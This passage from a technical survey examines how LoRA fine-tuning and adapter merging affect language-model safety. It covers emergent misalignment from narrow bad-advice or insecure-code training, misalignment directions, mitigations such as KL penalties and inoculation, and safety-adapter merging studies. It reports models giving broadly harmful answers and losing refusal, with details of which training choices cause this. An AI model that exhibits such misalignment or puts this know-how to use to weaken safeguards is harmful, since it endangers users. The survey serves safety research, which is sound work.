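| Full fine-tuning | 59.2% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 59.5% | 86.0% | 71.9% |
| Plain LoRA | 80.8% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 80.6% | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| Safe LoRA | 81.1% | 3.5% | 1.6% | 81.1% | 41.0% | 43.5% |
| Random features | 81.9% | 3.1% | 0.6% | 82.6% | 40.0% | 23.0% |
| Refusal features | 82.7% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 82.0% | 4.0% | 1.9% |

On clean data, plain LoRA produced only about 15 unsafe answers to the roughly 500 AdvBench prompts, so the remedy had little room to improve safety. It cut the number to about three. The results with harmful data are much more impressive. They are also more convincing than most results for protected directions because a random control showed that restricting the updates at random helped somewhat, but choosing the right features helped far more.

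The remedy lowered accuracy only slightly. Averaged over seven benchmarks, it scored 1.3 points below plain LoRA on clean data and 1.8 points below it with harmful data. Its gain over full fine-tuning is about 6 points when calculated from the individual benchmark scores, which average 68.7% for full fine-tuning. The paper reports a gain of about 19 points because it gives that average as 56.15%. The comparison with SaLoRA is also unreliable. SaLoRA scored only 19.7% on CommonsenseQA, about what guessing among five options would give, whereas Li and colleagues had found that it improved commonsense accuracy.

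Mahmoud and colleagues trained the autoencoder on a billion tokens, and they acknowledge that needing an autoencoder may make the method impractical at scale. Their safety tests count only unsafe answers to harmful prompts, so they wouldn't show whether the model also refuses more harmless prompts.

The Qwen2.5-7B results also count against the explanation behind the remedy. If fine-tuning weakened refusal by damping hallucination heads, the model should have become more truthful as it became less safe. But plain LoRA on clean data lowered its TruthfulQA score from 47.3% to 43.8% and raised its share of unsafe answers on StrongREJECT from 1.3% to 3.2%. With the remedy, which protects refusal, the TruthfulQA score was 49.3% and the unsafe share was 1.6%, both better than with plain LoRA.

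Mahmoud and colleagues tested the remedy only on fine-tuning for commonsense questions, not on the reversed adapter that had revealed the trade-off, so it is unknown whether the model could keep its accuracy at λ = −5 and still refuse. A method from *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) could be adapted to find out. It learns which part of a steering vector damages safety and removes that part while keeping the intended effect. A rank-1 adapter on the down-projection writes along a single vector b, so researchers could treat b the same way and repeat both tests. Removing only the refusal direction from b might not be enough, since earlier work on steering vectors found that this did not fully restore safety.

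## Narrow training data that changes behaviour broadly

Mahmoud and colleagues weakened refusal by running an adapter in reverse at several times its trained strength. Ordinary fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of its training data. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrow examples of bad conduct, such as insecure code or poor medical advice, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

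Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered by accident that training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour broadly, and described this in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, with no comment pointing out the flaws. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to code. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not. The effect was weaker in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model, which gave misaligned answers 4.7% of the time after training with a rank-32 adapter on every linear layer.

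Most later studies use the same eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and about 50 or more for coherence. The coherence cut-off excludes most gibberish. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the rate of misaligned answers depends on the scoring model, the cut-offs and the questions, and models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways.

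Emergent misalignment also differs from a loss of refusal. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested emergently misaligned models on StrongREJECT and saw no strong effect on how they handled harmful requests, even though the models gave harmful answers to harmless questions.

### One rank-1 adapter is enough

Models trained on insecure code are awkward to study because they often answer ordinary questions with code or nonsense. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent, compared with 67% for the earlier insecure-code model. The misalignment appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

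They then reduced the adapter to a single rank-1 update on the MLP down-projection of layer 24 of 48 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. This adapter has only 18,944 trained parameters, but it still made the model broadly misaligned.

The update's low rank does not necessarily mean it was weak. Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same kind of rank-1 adapter and an α of 256, which gives a multiplier α/r of 256. Their rank-32 adapter had an α of 64, which gives a multiplier of 2 under the standard rule.

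The adapter's position helps explain why its effect was so broad. A rank-1 update to a down-projection adds (a·x)b to the layer's output, where x is the layer's input, so it changes the output along the same vector b whatever the subject. For the update to affect only medical questions, a would have to be nearly orthogonal to the layer's inputs on every other subject. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar pattern in adapters trained for other tasks. When the model processed a training example and a passage about the battle of Trafalgar, the vectors that one adapter added nearly all lay along one line.

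In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on bad medical advice with nine rank-1 adapters, each on the down-projection of a different layer. The number a·x measures how strongly each adapter acts on each token, which makes the adapters unusually easy to interpret. Six of them contributed to misalignment in general, while two contributed only to misalignment on medical subjects.

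Soligo and colleagues also computed a misalignment direction, the average difference between the model's internal activity on misaligned and aligned answers. Removing this direction from other models' activity reduced their misalignment too, even when those models had larger adapters or different training data. The researchers concluded that training on different kinds of bad advice produces similar internal representations of misalignment.

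Limiting an adapter's rank and placement does not guarantee that its effects on behaviour will be narrow. Xue and Mirzasoleiman needed only a rank-1 adapter to teach refusal without much loss of reasoning. The adapter here was even smaller, confined to one matrix in one layer, but it caused unwanted changes in answers on nearly every subject.

### What later studies could reproduce

Rao and colleagues reproduced the misalignment by training a single rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice. However, they did not reproduce the transition that Turner and colleagues reported, in which the adapter's vectors change direction sharply at about the point in training where misalignment begins.

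Rao and colleagues looked for such a turn at step t by computing the cosine between v(t + 5) − v(t) and v(t − 5) − v(t), where v(t) is the adapter's vector at step t. A straight path gives −1 and a complete reversal gives +1. They found a spike near step 200 but no matching change in misalignment. The lack of a match is weak evidence against a transition, because the spike came from the rank-1 adapter and the misalignment rates came from the rank-32 run.

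Rao and colleagues also trained models on bad advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At first, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse the misalignment and protect the model from the second round of bad advice. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, challenged the idea of a shared misalignment direction. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the average cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical-advice model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3%.

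Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found partial overlap between the directions from four datasets in Qwen2.5-32B. They corrected for the directions that dominate the model's activity on all kinds of text, which make any two directions look more alike. After this correction, the highest cosine was 0.27, between insecure code and medical advice, and the other five pairs were between 0.03 and 0.12. The directions that Soligo and colleagues found may be similar partly because their datasets share a format, in which a user asks for advice and an assistant gives it.

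Format also affects how far misalignment spreads. Li and colleagues rewrote datasets in a different format without changing their content, for example by turning medical advice into Python functions. This reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. They also used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the answers tended to become, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

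This is consistent with how changes to a linear layer spread to inputs that overlap with the training inputs. "Broad" misalignment is therefore uneven. The eight standard questions are conversational and open-ended, so they may be among the prompts that advice datasets affect most.

Narrow fine-tuning may cause some misalignment even without bad examples. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on people's online answers to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some.

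### Lower rank did not make the change narrower

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of four ranks on every linear layer. The lowest rank produced the most misalignment.

| Rank | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 92% |
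| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 93% |

The higher-rank models answered more often in code, which cannot count as misaligned prose, but the misalignment rate also fell among their prose answers. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter strengthens a direction for malicious conduct already in the model, because this is an easy way to lower the training loss and the adapter cannot easily learn insecure coding as a separate skill. In support, they found that moving the instruction-tuned model along this direction lowered its loss on insecure code. But the same movement lowered its loss on secure code about 70% as fast, and training on secure code causes almost no misalignment.

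The strength of the update may also explain part of the trend. The experiment used the rank-stabilized multiplier α/√r. If α stayed at 64, as in the paper's other LoRA runs, the multiplier was 64 at rank 1 and 8 at rank 64. The rank-1 adapter might then have caused more misalignment because it changed the model more, which would also fit its lower coherence. The experiment included only one model per rank. The same experiment on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters gave misalignment rates of about 2% or less at every rank.

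When an instruction-tuned model was trained on insecure code, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned with a rank-32 LoRA adapter and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. This difference held across repeated runs. With full fine-tuning, no learning rate or training length tested raised the misaligned share of coherent prose answers above 1.6%. But after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, about 22% of answers were misaligned. Training every weight therefore does not prevent emergent misalignment, and the choice of data mattered much more than the choice of method.

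### Training only the narrow behaviour

Soligo and colleagues returned to the problem in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026). They tried to train a model to give bad medical advice while behaving normally on everything else. To do this, they added a penalty for changes on other subjects:

L = L_SFT + β D_KL.

Here L_SFT is the usual loss on the bad advice, β sets the strength of the penalty, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the trained model's next-token probabilities differ from the original model's.

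With LoRA, penalising divergence from the original model doesn't require a second copy of the model, because software can run the same one with the adapter off. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) uses this shortcut but computes the divergence on the training examples, so the penalty also hinders learning the intended behaviour. Computing it on prompts about other subjects would hinder only the spread of behaviour changes to those subjects.

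The penalty worked, so the model can learn the narrow behaviour. Soligo and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary training finds the general solution instead. The general solution is more efficient, meaning that an update of a given size reaches a lower training loss, and more stable, meaning that random disturbances to the update raise its loss less. This makes intuitive sense, since a narrow update has to detect medical questions as well as push the model towards bad advice, while a general update only has to do the second.

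Zhang and colleagues searched for a better solution without a penalty by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. No schedule gave meaningfully better alignment on other subjects at a similar or lower training loss. They acknowledge that all the runs may have reached the same solution, so the result only modestly supports the claim that narrow solutions are hard to find.

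Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalized changes in selected internal features rather than in the model's output. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct misaligned when strengthened and made a misaligned version safer when weakened. (For some features, the two directions were reversed.) If z is a feature's activity in the model during training and z₀ is its activity in the original model, the penalty for strengthening it is

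max(0, z − z₀)².

It is zero unless the feature becomes more active than it was originally, so training can change everything else freely.

Across six subjects, this reduced emergent misalignment by 93%. The models' success at giving the bad advice they were trained to give fell by only 4.1% in relative terms, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. But misalignment returned when training continued for long enough. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had begun to use other features or layers for the same purpose, which would be expected if the general solution remains an easier way to lower the loss.

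Drake and Eberstadt removed their misalignment direction from the model's activations while training a rank-32 adapter on insecure code, then stopped removing it for the test. In the test, 2.0% of the model's coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they had removed a random direction instead. The model still wrote insecure code about as often.

When they fully fine-tuned a 7B model on bad medical advice, they instead steered it away from the misaligned direction during training. Misalignment rose from 24% to 50%, with similar increases in all three training runs. To fit the data despite the steering, the weights had to push harder in that direction, and the extra push remained when the steering stopped.

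Drake and Eberstadt used a simpler method, called inoculation, which changes the data. They added a prompt that presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise the user had requested. In the instruction-tuned model, this cut misalignment from 4.75% to zero. It also weakened the narrow behaviour, reducing the share of coherent code that was insecure from 28% to 10%.

### Turning the adapter down

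If broad misalignment needs a stronger adapter than the narrow behaviour does, a user could reduce the adapter's weight λ until only the narrow behaviour is left. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, provide the closest test of this. They took adapters trained on bad medical and risky financial advice, for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and diluted each with another adapter:

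ΔW = (1 − m)ΔW_bad + mΔW_other,

where m is the other adapter's share. They first rescaled the other adapter, matrix by matrix, to the same size as the bad one.

The emergent behaviour was giving misaligned answers to the eight general questions, and the trained behaviour was giving them to versions of those questions set in medicine or finance. Retention is the rate of misaligned answers after dilution as a percentage of the undiluted adapter's rate. The original models gave no misaligned answers to either set of questions, so 0% retention means that the behaviour has disappeared.

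The table shows retention when a random adapter made up 25% of the mixture. (The paper's caption gives 50%, but its rows give 25%, which fits the other results better.)

| Bad adapter | Emergent behaviour retained | Trained behaviour retained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 38% | 67% |
| Qwen, financial | 87% | 88% |
| Llama, medical | 36% | 56% |
| Llama, financial | 60% | 68% |

Dilution with a harmless trained adapter gave the same ordering. At m = 0.1, the Qwen medical adapter retained 78% of its emergent behaviour and about 86% of its trained behaviour. At m = 0.4, it retained 10% and about 37%. Across four bad adapters and seven values of m, the trained behaviour survived significantly better than the emergent behaviour in 22 of 28 cases and significantly worse in none.

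Turning an adapter down can therefore separate the two behaviours, but only partly. Removing 90% of the emergent misalignment from the Qwen medical adapter also removed 63% of the behaviour it was trained for. That trained behaviour was harmful too, so Zhou and Rodolà warn that someone who checks a merged model only for broad misalignment could miss that it still gives bad medical advice.

A threshold in later layers could produce this pattern. In the earlier rank-one example with a threshold of 0.4, suppose the input shifted by 1 is a medical question and the input shifted by 0.6 is a general question. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.75 reduces the medical effect from 0.6 to 0.35, or 58% of its original size, and the general effect from 0.2 to 0.05, or 25%.

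Dilution differs from reducing λ because it also adds a second adapter. Zhou and Rodolà say that only scaling the bad adapter gave the same ordering, but they report no figures for this control. In another experiment, which gives indirect evidence, they kept a random 75% of the entries in each medical update and set the rest to zero. This weakens the update by a quarter on average unless the remaining entries are scaled up. Emergent and trained retention were 48% and 67% for Qwen, and 36% and 59% for Llama.

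These figures are close to those in the table, where the bad adapter was also at 75% strength. Zhou and Rodolà take them as evidence that the update stores the trained behaviour more redundantly, but simple weakening could explain much of the result in both experiments.

The outcome also depends on what the second adapter does. Zhou and Rodolà mixed the medical and financial adapters, which had learned different narrow behaviours, at half strength each. The Qwen model kept 95% of its emergent misalignment and the Llama model kept 92%, measured against the average of the two adapters' separate rates. With a harmless adapter as the other half, about 1% remained. A retrieval adapter that Zhou and Rodolà did not rescale removed both the trained and the emergent misalignment when it made up only 10% of the mixture.

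Training one adapter on two tasks together can also produce an ability that merging two separately trained adapters does not match. Zhou and Rodolà studied adapters that answer questions about another model's internal activity. In 23.7% of cases, an adapter trained jointly on two such tasks identified a word that the other model was concealing, although neither task had taught it to do so. Adapters trained on only one of the tasks reached at most 9.5%, and the best merge of the two reached 12.6%. Testing two adapters separately, or even merged, may therefore not reveal what a single adapter would learn from both datasets.

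## Merging a safety adapter with capability adapters

A developer can train one adapter to refuse harmful requests and others for mathematics or programming, then merge them into a single model, rather than train one adapter on every task. This lets the developer add a capability without repeating the safety training. However, the merged model often does each task worse than the separate adapters did, and it may refuse fewer harmful requests.

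### Three ways to combine two adapters

Take two adapters with updates B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, with the multiplier α/r folded into each B. The simplest merge adds the updates, each with its own weight:

ΔW = λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂.

If both weights are 0.5, each update keeps half its strength.

Another method averages the factors first and multiplies them afterwards:

ΔW = ½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

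Each original update now has a quarter of its strength. The products B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ are cross-terms that belong to neither adapter. A determines which inputs an adapter responds to and B determines how the output changes, so each cross-term responds to one adapter's inputs with the other adapter's output changes.

Suppose a rank-1 safety adapter has a₁ = (1, 0), which matches harmful requests, and b₁, which pushes towards refusal. A mathematics adapter has a₂ = (0, 1), which matches mathematics problems, and b₂, which pushes towards a worked solution. Adding the two updates at half strength gives 0.5b₁ for a harmful request and 0.5b₂ for a mathematics problem. Averaging the factors separately gives a = (0.5, 0.5) and b = 0.5b₁ + 0.5b₂, so both inputs produce 0.25b₁ + 0.25b₂. The merged adapter therefore pushes the model towards refusal as strongly on mathematics problems as on harmful requests.

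The result of averaging factors also depends on an arbitrary choice of signs. Reversing the signs of both B₁ and A₁ leaves their product unchanged but reverses the cross-terms. For example, averaging an adapter's factors with those of a copy that has both signs reversed gives zero, even though the two adapters are equivalent.

Concatenation avoids these problems by placing the Bs side by side and stacking the As:

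[λ₁B₁  λ₂B₂] [A₁; A₂] = λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂.

Concatenating adapters is the same as adding their updates, but it stores the result as a larger adapter. Two rank-8 adapters become one rank-16 adapter, whereas averaging their factors keeps the rank at 8. Even without cross-terms, the adapters can still affect each other, because later layers receive inputs that both have changed.

### Four LoRI adapters in one model

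Zhang, You and colleagues (2025), in *LoRI*, designed a kind of adapter specifically for merging. A stays fixed at its random starting values, and only B is trained. Rows of independent random matrices are nearly orthogonal when they have thousands of entries, so A₁A₂ᵀ is close to zero. The inner product of two updates, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, is

tr(B₁A₁A₂ᵀB₂ᵀ),

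so it should also be close to zero whatever the Bs learn.

This version is called LoRI-D. A sparser version, LoRI-S, first trains all of B and selects the 10% of entries with the largest values across the whole model. It then resets B to zero and trains again, changing only those entries. At rank 32 on Llama-3-8B, ordinary LoRA trained 84 million parameters, LoRI-D 44 million and LoRI-S 4.4 million.

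Zhang and colleagues trained separate adapters for language understanding, mathematics, programming and safety. They trained the safety adapter on general instructions and 2,000 safety examples. The safety score is the percentage of harmful requests in the HEx-PHI test set that the model refused. The programming score, pass@10, is the percentage of HumanEval problems that the model solved in at least one of ten attempts.

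All four adapters were merged with the same weight, 0.4 each for LoRA and LoRI-D and 0.3 each for LoRI-S, rather than with weights reflecting a user's preferences. The table also includes two methods that remove entries from the factors before merging. TIES drops small entries and resolves sign conflicts, while DARE drops random entries and scales up the rest.

| Adapters and merge | Language understanding | GSM8K | HumanEval pass@10 | HEx-PHI |
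|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, separate | 87.1 | 64.4 | 50.8 | 91.6 |
| LoRA, concatenated | 85.0 | 57.8 | 22.3 | 84.4 |
| LoRA, factors combined | 84.8 | 54.1 | 23.3 | 79.4 |
| LoRA, TIES | 72.6 | 24.0 | 51.7 | 77.8 |
| LoRA, DARE | 79.1 | 48.9 | 53.5 | 74.1 |
| LoRI-D, separate | 87.3 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 92.8 |
| LoRI-D, concatenated | 83.2 | 55.8 | 62.2 | 86.6 |
| LoRI-D, factors combined | 82.5 | 53.8 | 60.3 | 85.9 |
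| LoRI-S, separate | 86.8 | 62.7 | 59.6 | 93.8 |
| LoRI-S, concatenated | 81.2 | 45.2 | 54.0 | 84.7 |

LoRI-D kept nearly all of its programming ability after merging by concatenation, scoring 62.2% compared with 63.2% for the separate programming adapter. Ordinary LoRA fell from 50.8% to 22.3%. The sparse masks didn't help here, since LoRI-S, which uses them, did worse than LoRI-D on every test after merging.

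Zhang and colleagues conclude that LoRI adapters interfere minimally with each other, but the safety results don't support this well. With LoRI-D, refusals fell from 92.8% to 86.6%, so the share of harmful requests the model didn't refuse nearly doubled, from 7.2% to 13.4%. With ordinary LoRA, refusals fell by 7.2 points, only one point more than with LoRI-D. LoRA also lost less than LoRI-D in language understanding and mathematics.

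The programming result doesn't seem to involve the safety adapter. Ordinary LoRA scored 21.8% on HumanEval when the researchers left that adapter out and merged the other three with weights of 0.5. The language-understanding adapter is a plausible cause, because TIES and DARE restored programming while reducing language understanding. Merging different pairs of adapters would show whether it is responsible.

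The pattern was different on Mistral-7B. Concatenating ordinary LoRA adapters barely changed the programming score, which fell from 45.3% to 44.1%, but lowered the refusal rate from 91.9% to 75.6%. With LoRI-D, the refusal rate fell less, from 94.7% to 83.8%.

Some of the loss may come from the safety adapter's lower weight rather than from interference by the other adapters. At λ = 0.4, the safety adapter has less than half its trained strength, and diluting an adapter can weaken both its trained and emergent behaviours. The missing control is a test of the safety adapter alone at λ = 0.4. If the adapter alone also refused about 86% of harmful requests, its lower strength would explain the loss.

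Orthogonality may not explain LoRI-D's advantage either. Ordinary LoRA adapters also start from random As, so their updates could be nearly orthogonal if each run used a different seed and A changed little during training. Freezing A also changes what an adapter learns. A better test would compare LoRI adapters with different random As to LoRI adapters that share one A. With a shared A, combining the factors produces no unwanted cross-terms, because every B multiplies the same A.

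Cross-terms seem to have reduced ordinary LoRA's refusal score, which was five points lower when the factors were combined than when they were concatenated. For LoRI-D, the difference was only 0.7 points. But the paper's formula for combining factors also shrinks each original update from 0.4 to 0.16 (0.4²) of its trained strength, so cross-terms aren't the only difference between the two methods. If the software instead applied √0.4 to each factor, the original updates would have stayed at 0.4, which might explain why most of the scores are so close.

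### Learning safety first

Zhang and colleagues thought merging was not enough where safety is critical, so they also tried training in sequence. They first trained an adapter on the safety data, then continued training separate copies of it on language understanding, mathematics and programming.

Ordinary LoRA lost much of its safety training, especially after training on the roughly 170,000 language-understanding examples. LoRI-D lost less, and LoRI-S preserved safety best, even refusing more harmful requests than a LoRI-D adapter trained only on safety. The paper shows these results in a graph, without exact scores.

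In LoRI-S, the second stage changes only the entries of B selected for the new task, so the rest keep the values they had after safety training. Zhang and colleagues report an average overlap of about 1% between the entries selected for different tasks. If this is a percentage of all entries, it matches chance, since two random selections of 10% would share 10% × 10% = 1%. The second stage would then change about a tenth of the entries used for safety. Changing entries that weren't selected for safety can also affect refusal, because all the entries of B act together on a harmful prompt.

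LoRI-S also generally learned the new tasks less well than LoRI-D, so some of its safety advantage may come from changing the model less overall. Comparing checkpoints with the same mathematics or programming score would separate this effect from the benefit of choosing which entries to train.

This procedure also differs from merging because it produces a separate safe adapter for each capability, such as mathematics or programming. A developer who wants all the capabilities in one model must still merge these adapters or train one adapter on every task in turn.

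### What the adapters do before merging

In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) merged four publicly shared adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, described as mathematics, programming, general language and medical adapters. The experiment measured damage to the original model's abilities. None of the four was a safety adapter, and the researchers didn't test refusal, so the results don't show whether safety survives merging.

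| Adapter weight λ | GSM8K | HumanEval pass@1 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adapters) | 0.707 | 0.628 | 0.154 |
| 0.3 | 0.675 | 0.598 | 0.174 |
| 0.5 | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.170 |
| 1 | 0.603 | 0.445 | 0.142 |

Adding the adapters' updates at full strength, which Aharon and colleagues call naive merging, lowered accuracy on both GSM8K and HumanEval. Halving every adapter's weight nearly restored the GSM8K score and reversed part of the drop on HumanEval. TIES gave similar results, scoring 0.712 on GSM8K and 0.543 on HumanEval.

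None of the four adapters clearly improved GSM8K by itself, and the programming adapter alone lowered HumanEval to 0.598, so leaving the adapters out might be best on these two tests. This makes it hard to conclude that a weight of 0.5 stops the adapters from interfering with one another. A safety adapter, by contrast, is meant to change the model's behaviour, so halving its weight could also reduce its benefit.

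The adapters' separate effects may explain nearly all of the merged model's loss on GSM8K. Alone, the mathematics adapter lowered the score by 4.7 points and the general language adapter by 5.3, while the medical adapter raised it by 1.6. A later run with only the programming adapter scored about 2.2 points below the baseline. These changes add up to a loss of 10.6 points, and the merged model lost 10.4. Each estimate has a standard error of more than a point, so such a close match is partly luck, but the loss can be explained without any conflict between the adapters.

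The effects of merged adapters are not always additive. On Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, one adapter raised the GSM8K score by 2.9 points and another lowered it by 13.3, but merging them lowered it by only 5.1 points, less than the 10.4 expected from adding the two effects.

A defective adapter can make merging look much worse than it is. Aharon and colleagues first included two adapters that they later rejected. One was so small that it had virtually no effect. The other came from Llama-3, an earlier version of the model, though it was publicly listed as compatible with Llama-3.1. The original set of four, which included both, lowered GSM8K accuracy by 21.7 points, compared with 9.2 points for the four approved adapters in the same series of runs. Adding only the Llama-3 adapter to the approved set reduced accuracy from 0.615 to 0.381, while adding only the small one reduced it to 0.612.

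Aharon and colleagues attribute the damage to the mismatch between model versions. This is plausible, but the update was also almost three times as large as the biggest approved adapter's, and its training data may have been poor. Testing the update on Llama-3, the model it was made for, would show how much of the damage the mismatch caused.

Aharon and colleagues' audit checks the base model and the size of the update, so it would not identify an adapter that damages refusal. They acknowledge that a harmful adapter could pass. To assess safety, developers would also need to measure harmful compliance and over-refusal with each adapter alone before looking for interference in the merged model.

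### Whether orthogonality prevents interference

Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, argue that making updates orthogonal to each other is not enough, because what matters is how each adapter responds to the other task's inputs. If h₁ is an input from the first task, the merged layer produces

(W₀ + B₁A₁)h₁ + B₂A₂h₁.

The first part is the output of the model with only the first adapter, and the second is the disturbance from the other adapter. LoRI makes A₁A₂ᵀ small, but this doesn't make A₂h₁ small. On average, a random A maps inputs of the same norm to outputs of the same norm, whatever task the inputs come from.

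For example, the vectors a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1) are orthogonal, but the input (0.6, 0.8) has a nonzero dot product with each. If a₁ belongs to a safety adapter and a₂ to a chemistry adapter, a dangerous chemistry question could activate both adapters.

Zhang and Zhou's method, OSRM, instead starts A₂ in directions where the first task's inputs have little activity. They collect those inputs as the rows of a matrix H₁ and solve

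minimize ‖A₂H₁ᵀ‖², subject to A₂A₂ᵀ = I.

The constraint rules out the useless solution A₂ = 0. The best A₂ consists of the r directions in which the inputs vary least, found by an eigendecomposition of their covariance matrix. If three directions had variances of 4, 1 and 0.01, a rank-1 adapter would start with the third direction.

OSRM resembles GuardSpace, which keeps an adapter away from the directions that harmful prompts use. GuardSpace keeps its projector fixed, but OSRM lets A₂ change during training because freezing it made the adapter much worse at its own task. Zhang and Zhou found that A₂ moved by at most about 14%, so much of the initial separation should remain, though this is not guaranteed.

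OSRM was tested on eight language-understanding tasks, none involving safety. When the updates of eight RoBERTa-large adapters were added together, the average score was 70.0 with ordinary LoRA and 76.6 with OSRM. The separate adapters averaged about 88 either way, so OSRM recovered a little over a third of the score lost in merging. OSRM also raised the average with four other merging methods, but it lowered some individual scores. With one method, the score on a question-answering task fell from 87.4 to 72.0.

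OSRM is good evidence that an adapter's response to other tasks' inputs matters. But like GuardSpace, it may struggle with subjects such as chemistry, where harmful and harmless requests have much in common.

Making the adapters' outputs orthogonal did not clearly help when Zhang, Ding and colleagues merged pairs of adapters for SDXL, an image generator (*Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, 2025). Their method randomly chose which adapter could contribute to each number in a layer's output. The two adapters never changed the same number, so their contributions were exactly orthogonal.

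Because removing contributions at random can itself reduce image quality, the researchers also tested ordinary dropout as a control. It removed half of each adapter's contributions without preventing overlap. They made 1,740 images with each method, using 30 adapters for different visual concepts. For each pair of images, five people judged which better represented both concepts, and the majority decided. The orthogonal method won 52.7% of its comparisons with ordinary dropout, so strict orthogonality made little difference. Adding the updates without dropout beat the orthogonal method 81.3% of the time, probably because it gave better image quality.

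Zhang and colleagues conclude that orthogonality does not ensure that adapters' meanings combine properly. One reason is that outputs orthogonal in one layer may not stay orthogonal in the next. Suppose one adapter contributes (1, 0) and another contributes (0, −1). These vectors are orthogonal and sum to (1, −1), but a later unit that adds the two coordinates gets zero, so the adapters' contributions cancel.

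Since this experiment used images, it is only indirect evidence about merging refusal with mathematics. Aharon and colleagues ran a small test on a language model in which they removed the part of each update that lay in the output directions of earlier updates before adding it. GSM8K accuracy was 0.635, compared with 0.615 for naive merging, and HumanEval accuracy stayed at 0.476. The projection helped little, if at all, although these adapters left little benefit to preserve.

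### Reasoning traces that returned

Merging may also bring back a behaviour that one adapter had suppressed. Zou (2026), in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, trained two rank-16 adapters for Qwen3-14B, a model that can write out its reasoning before answering. One continued the model's pre-training on medical text, and the other taught it to follow instructions. The merged update was

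ΔW = mΔW_text + (1 − m)ΔW_instructions,

where m is the share of the medical-text adapter.

Zou counted answers with signs of written reasoning, such as "Step 1" or a marker that opens the model's thoughts. As m increased, these signs appeared even when the prompt prohibited reasoning. Zou attributes this to a conflict in which the medical-text adapter reactivates a behaviour that the instruction adapter suppresses.

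A simpler explanation is that increasing m also weakens the instruction adapter, which had been suppressing the behaviour. At m = 0.8, a fifth of that adapter's strength remains. The smaller Qwen3-8B, with no adapters, showed signs of reasoning in 64% to 72% of its answers under the strictest prohibition, so the behaviour may return as the suppression weakens. Running the instruction adapter alone at weight 1 − m would show whether the medical-text adapter contributes anything.

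Zou's main result, a 3- to 15-fold increase in reasoning traces, comes from comparing the medical-text adapter alone (m = 1) with the instruction adapter alone (m = 0), so it does not measure the effect of merging them. Zou describes a rise at intermediate values of m but gives no table of the rates. Zou acknowledges that the training data may have contained written reasoning, so the medical-text adapter could have learned the behaviour directly.

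The experiment did not include a safety adapter, but reducing such an adapter's weight to merge it with others could also weaken refusal, even if the adapters do not conflict.

### Predicting which adapters will merge well

If developers could predict a bad merge early in training, they could change the data or decide to keep the adapters separate. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, propose a method for this called MergeProbe. They define an adapter's retention as

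(merged score − original score) / (separate adapter's score − original score).

Suppose a model refuses 40% of harmful requests on its own, 90% with a safety adapter, and 70% after that adapter is merged with a capability adapter. The merged model keeps 30 of the 50 percentage points that the safety adapter added, so retention is 60%. Retention can differ between the two adapters in a pair, since a mathematics adapter may reduce refusals without the safety adapter reducing mathematical performance.

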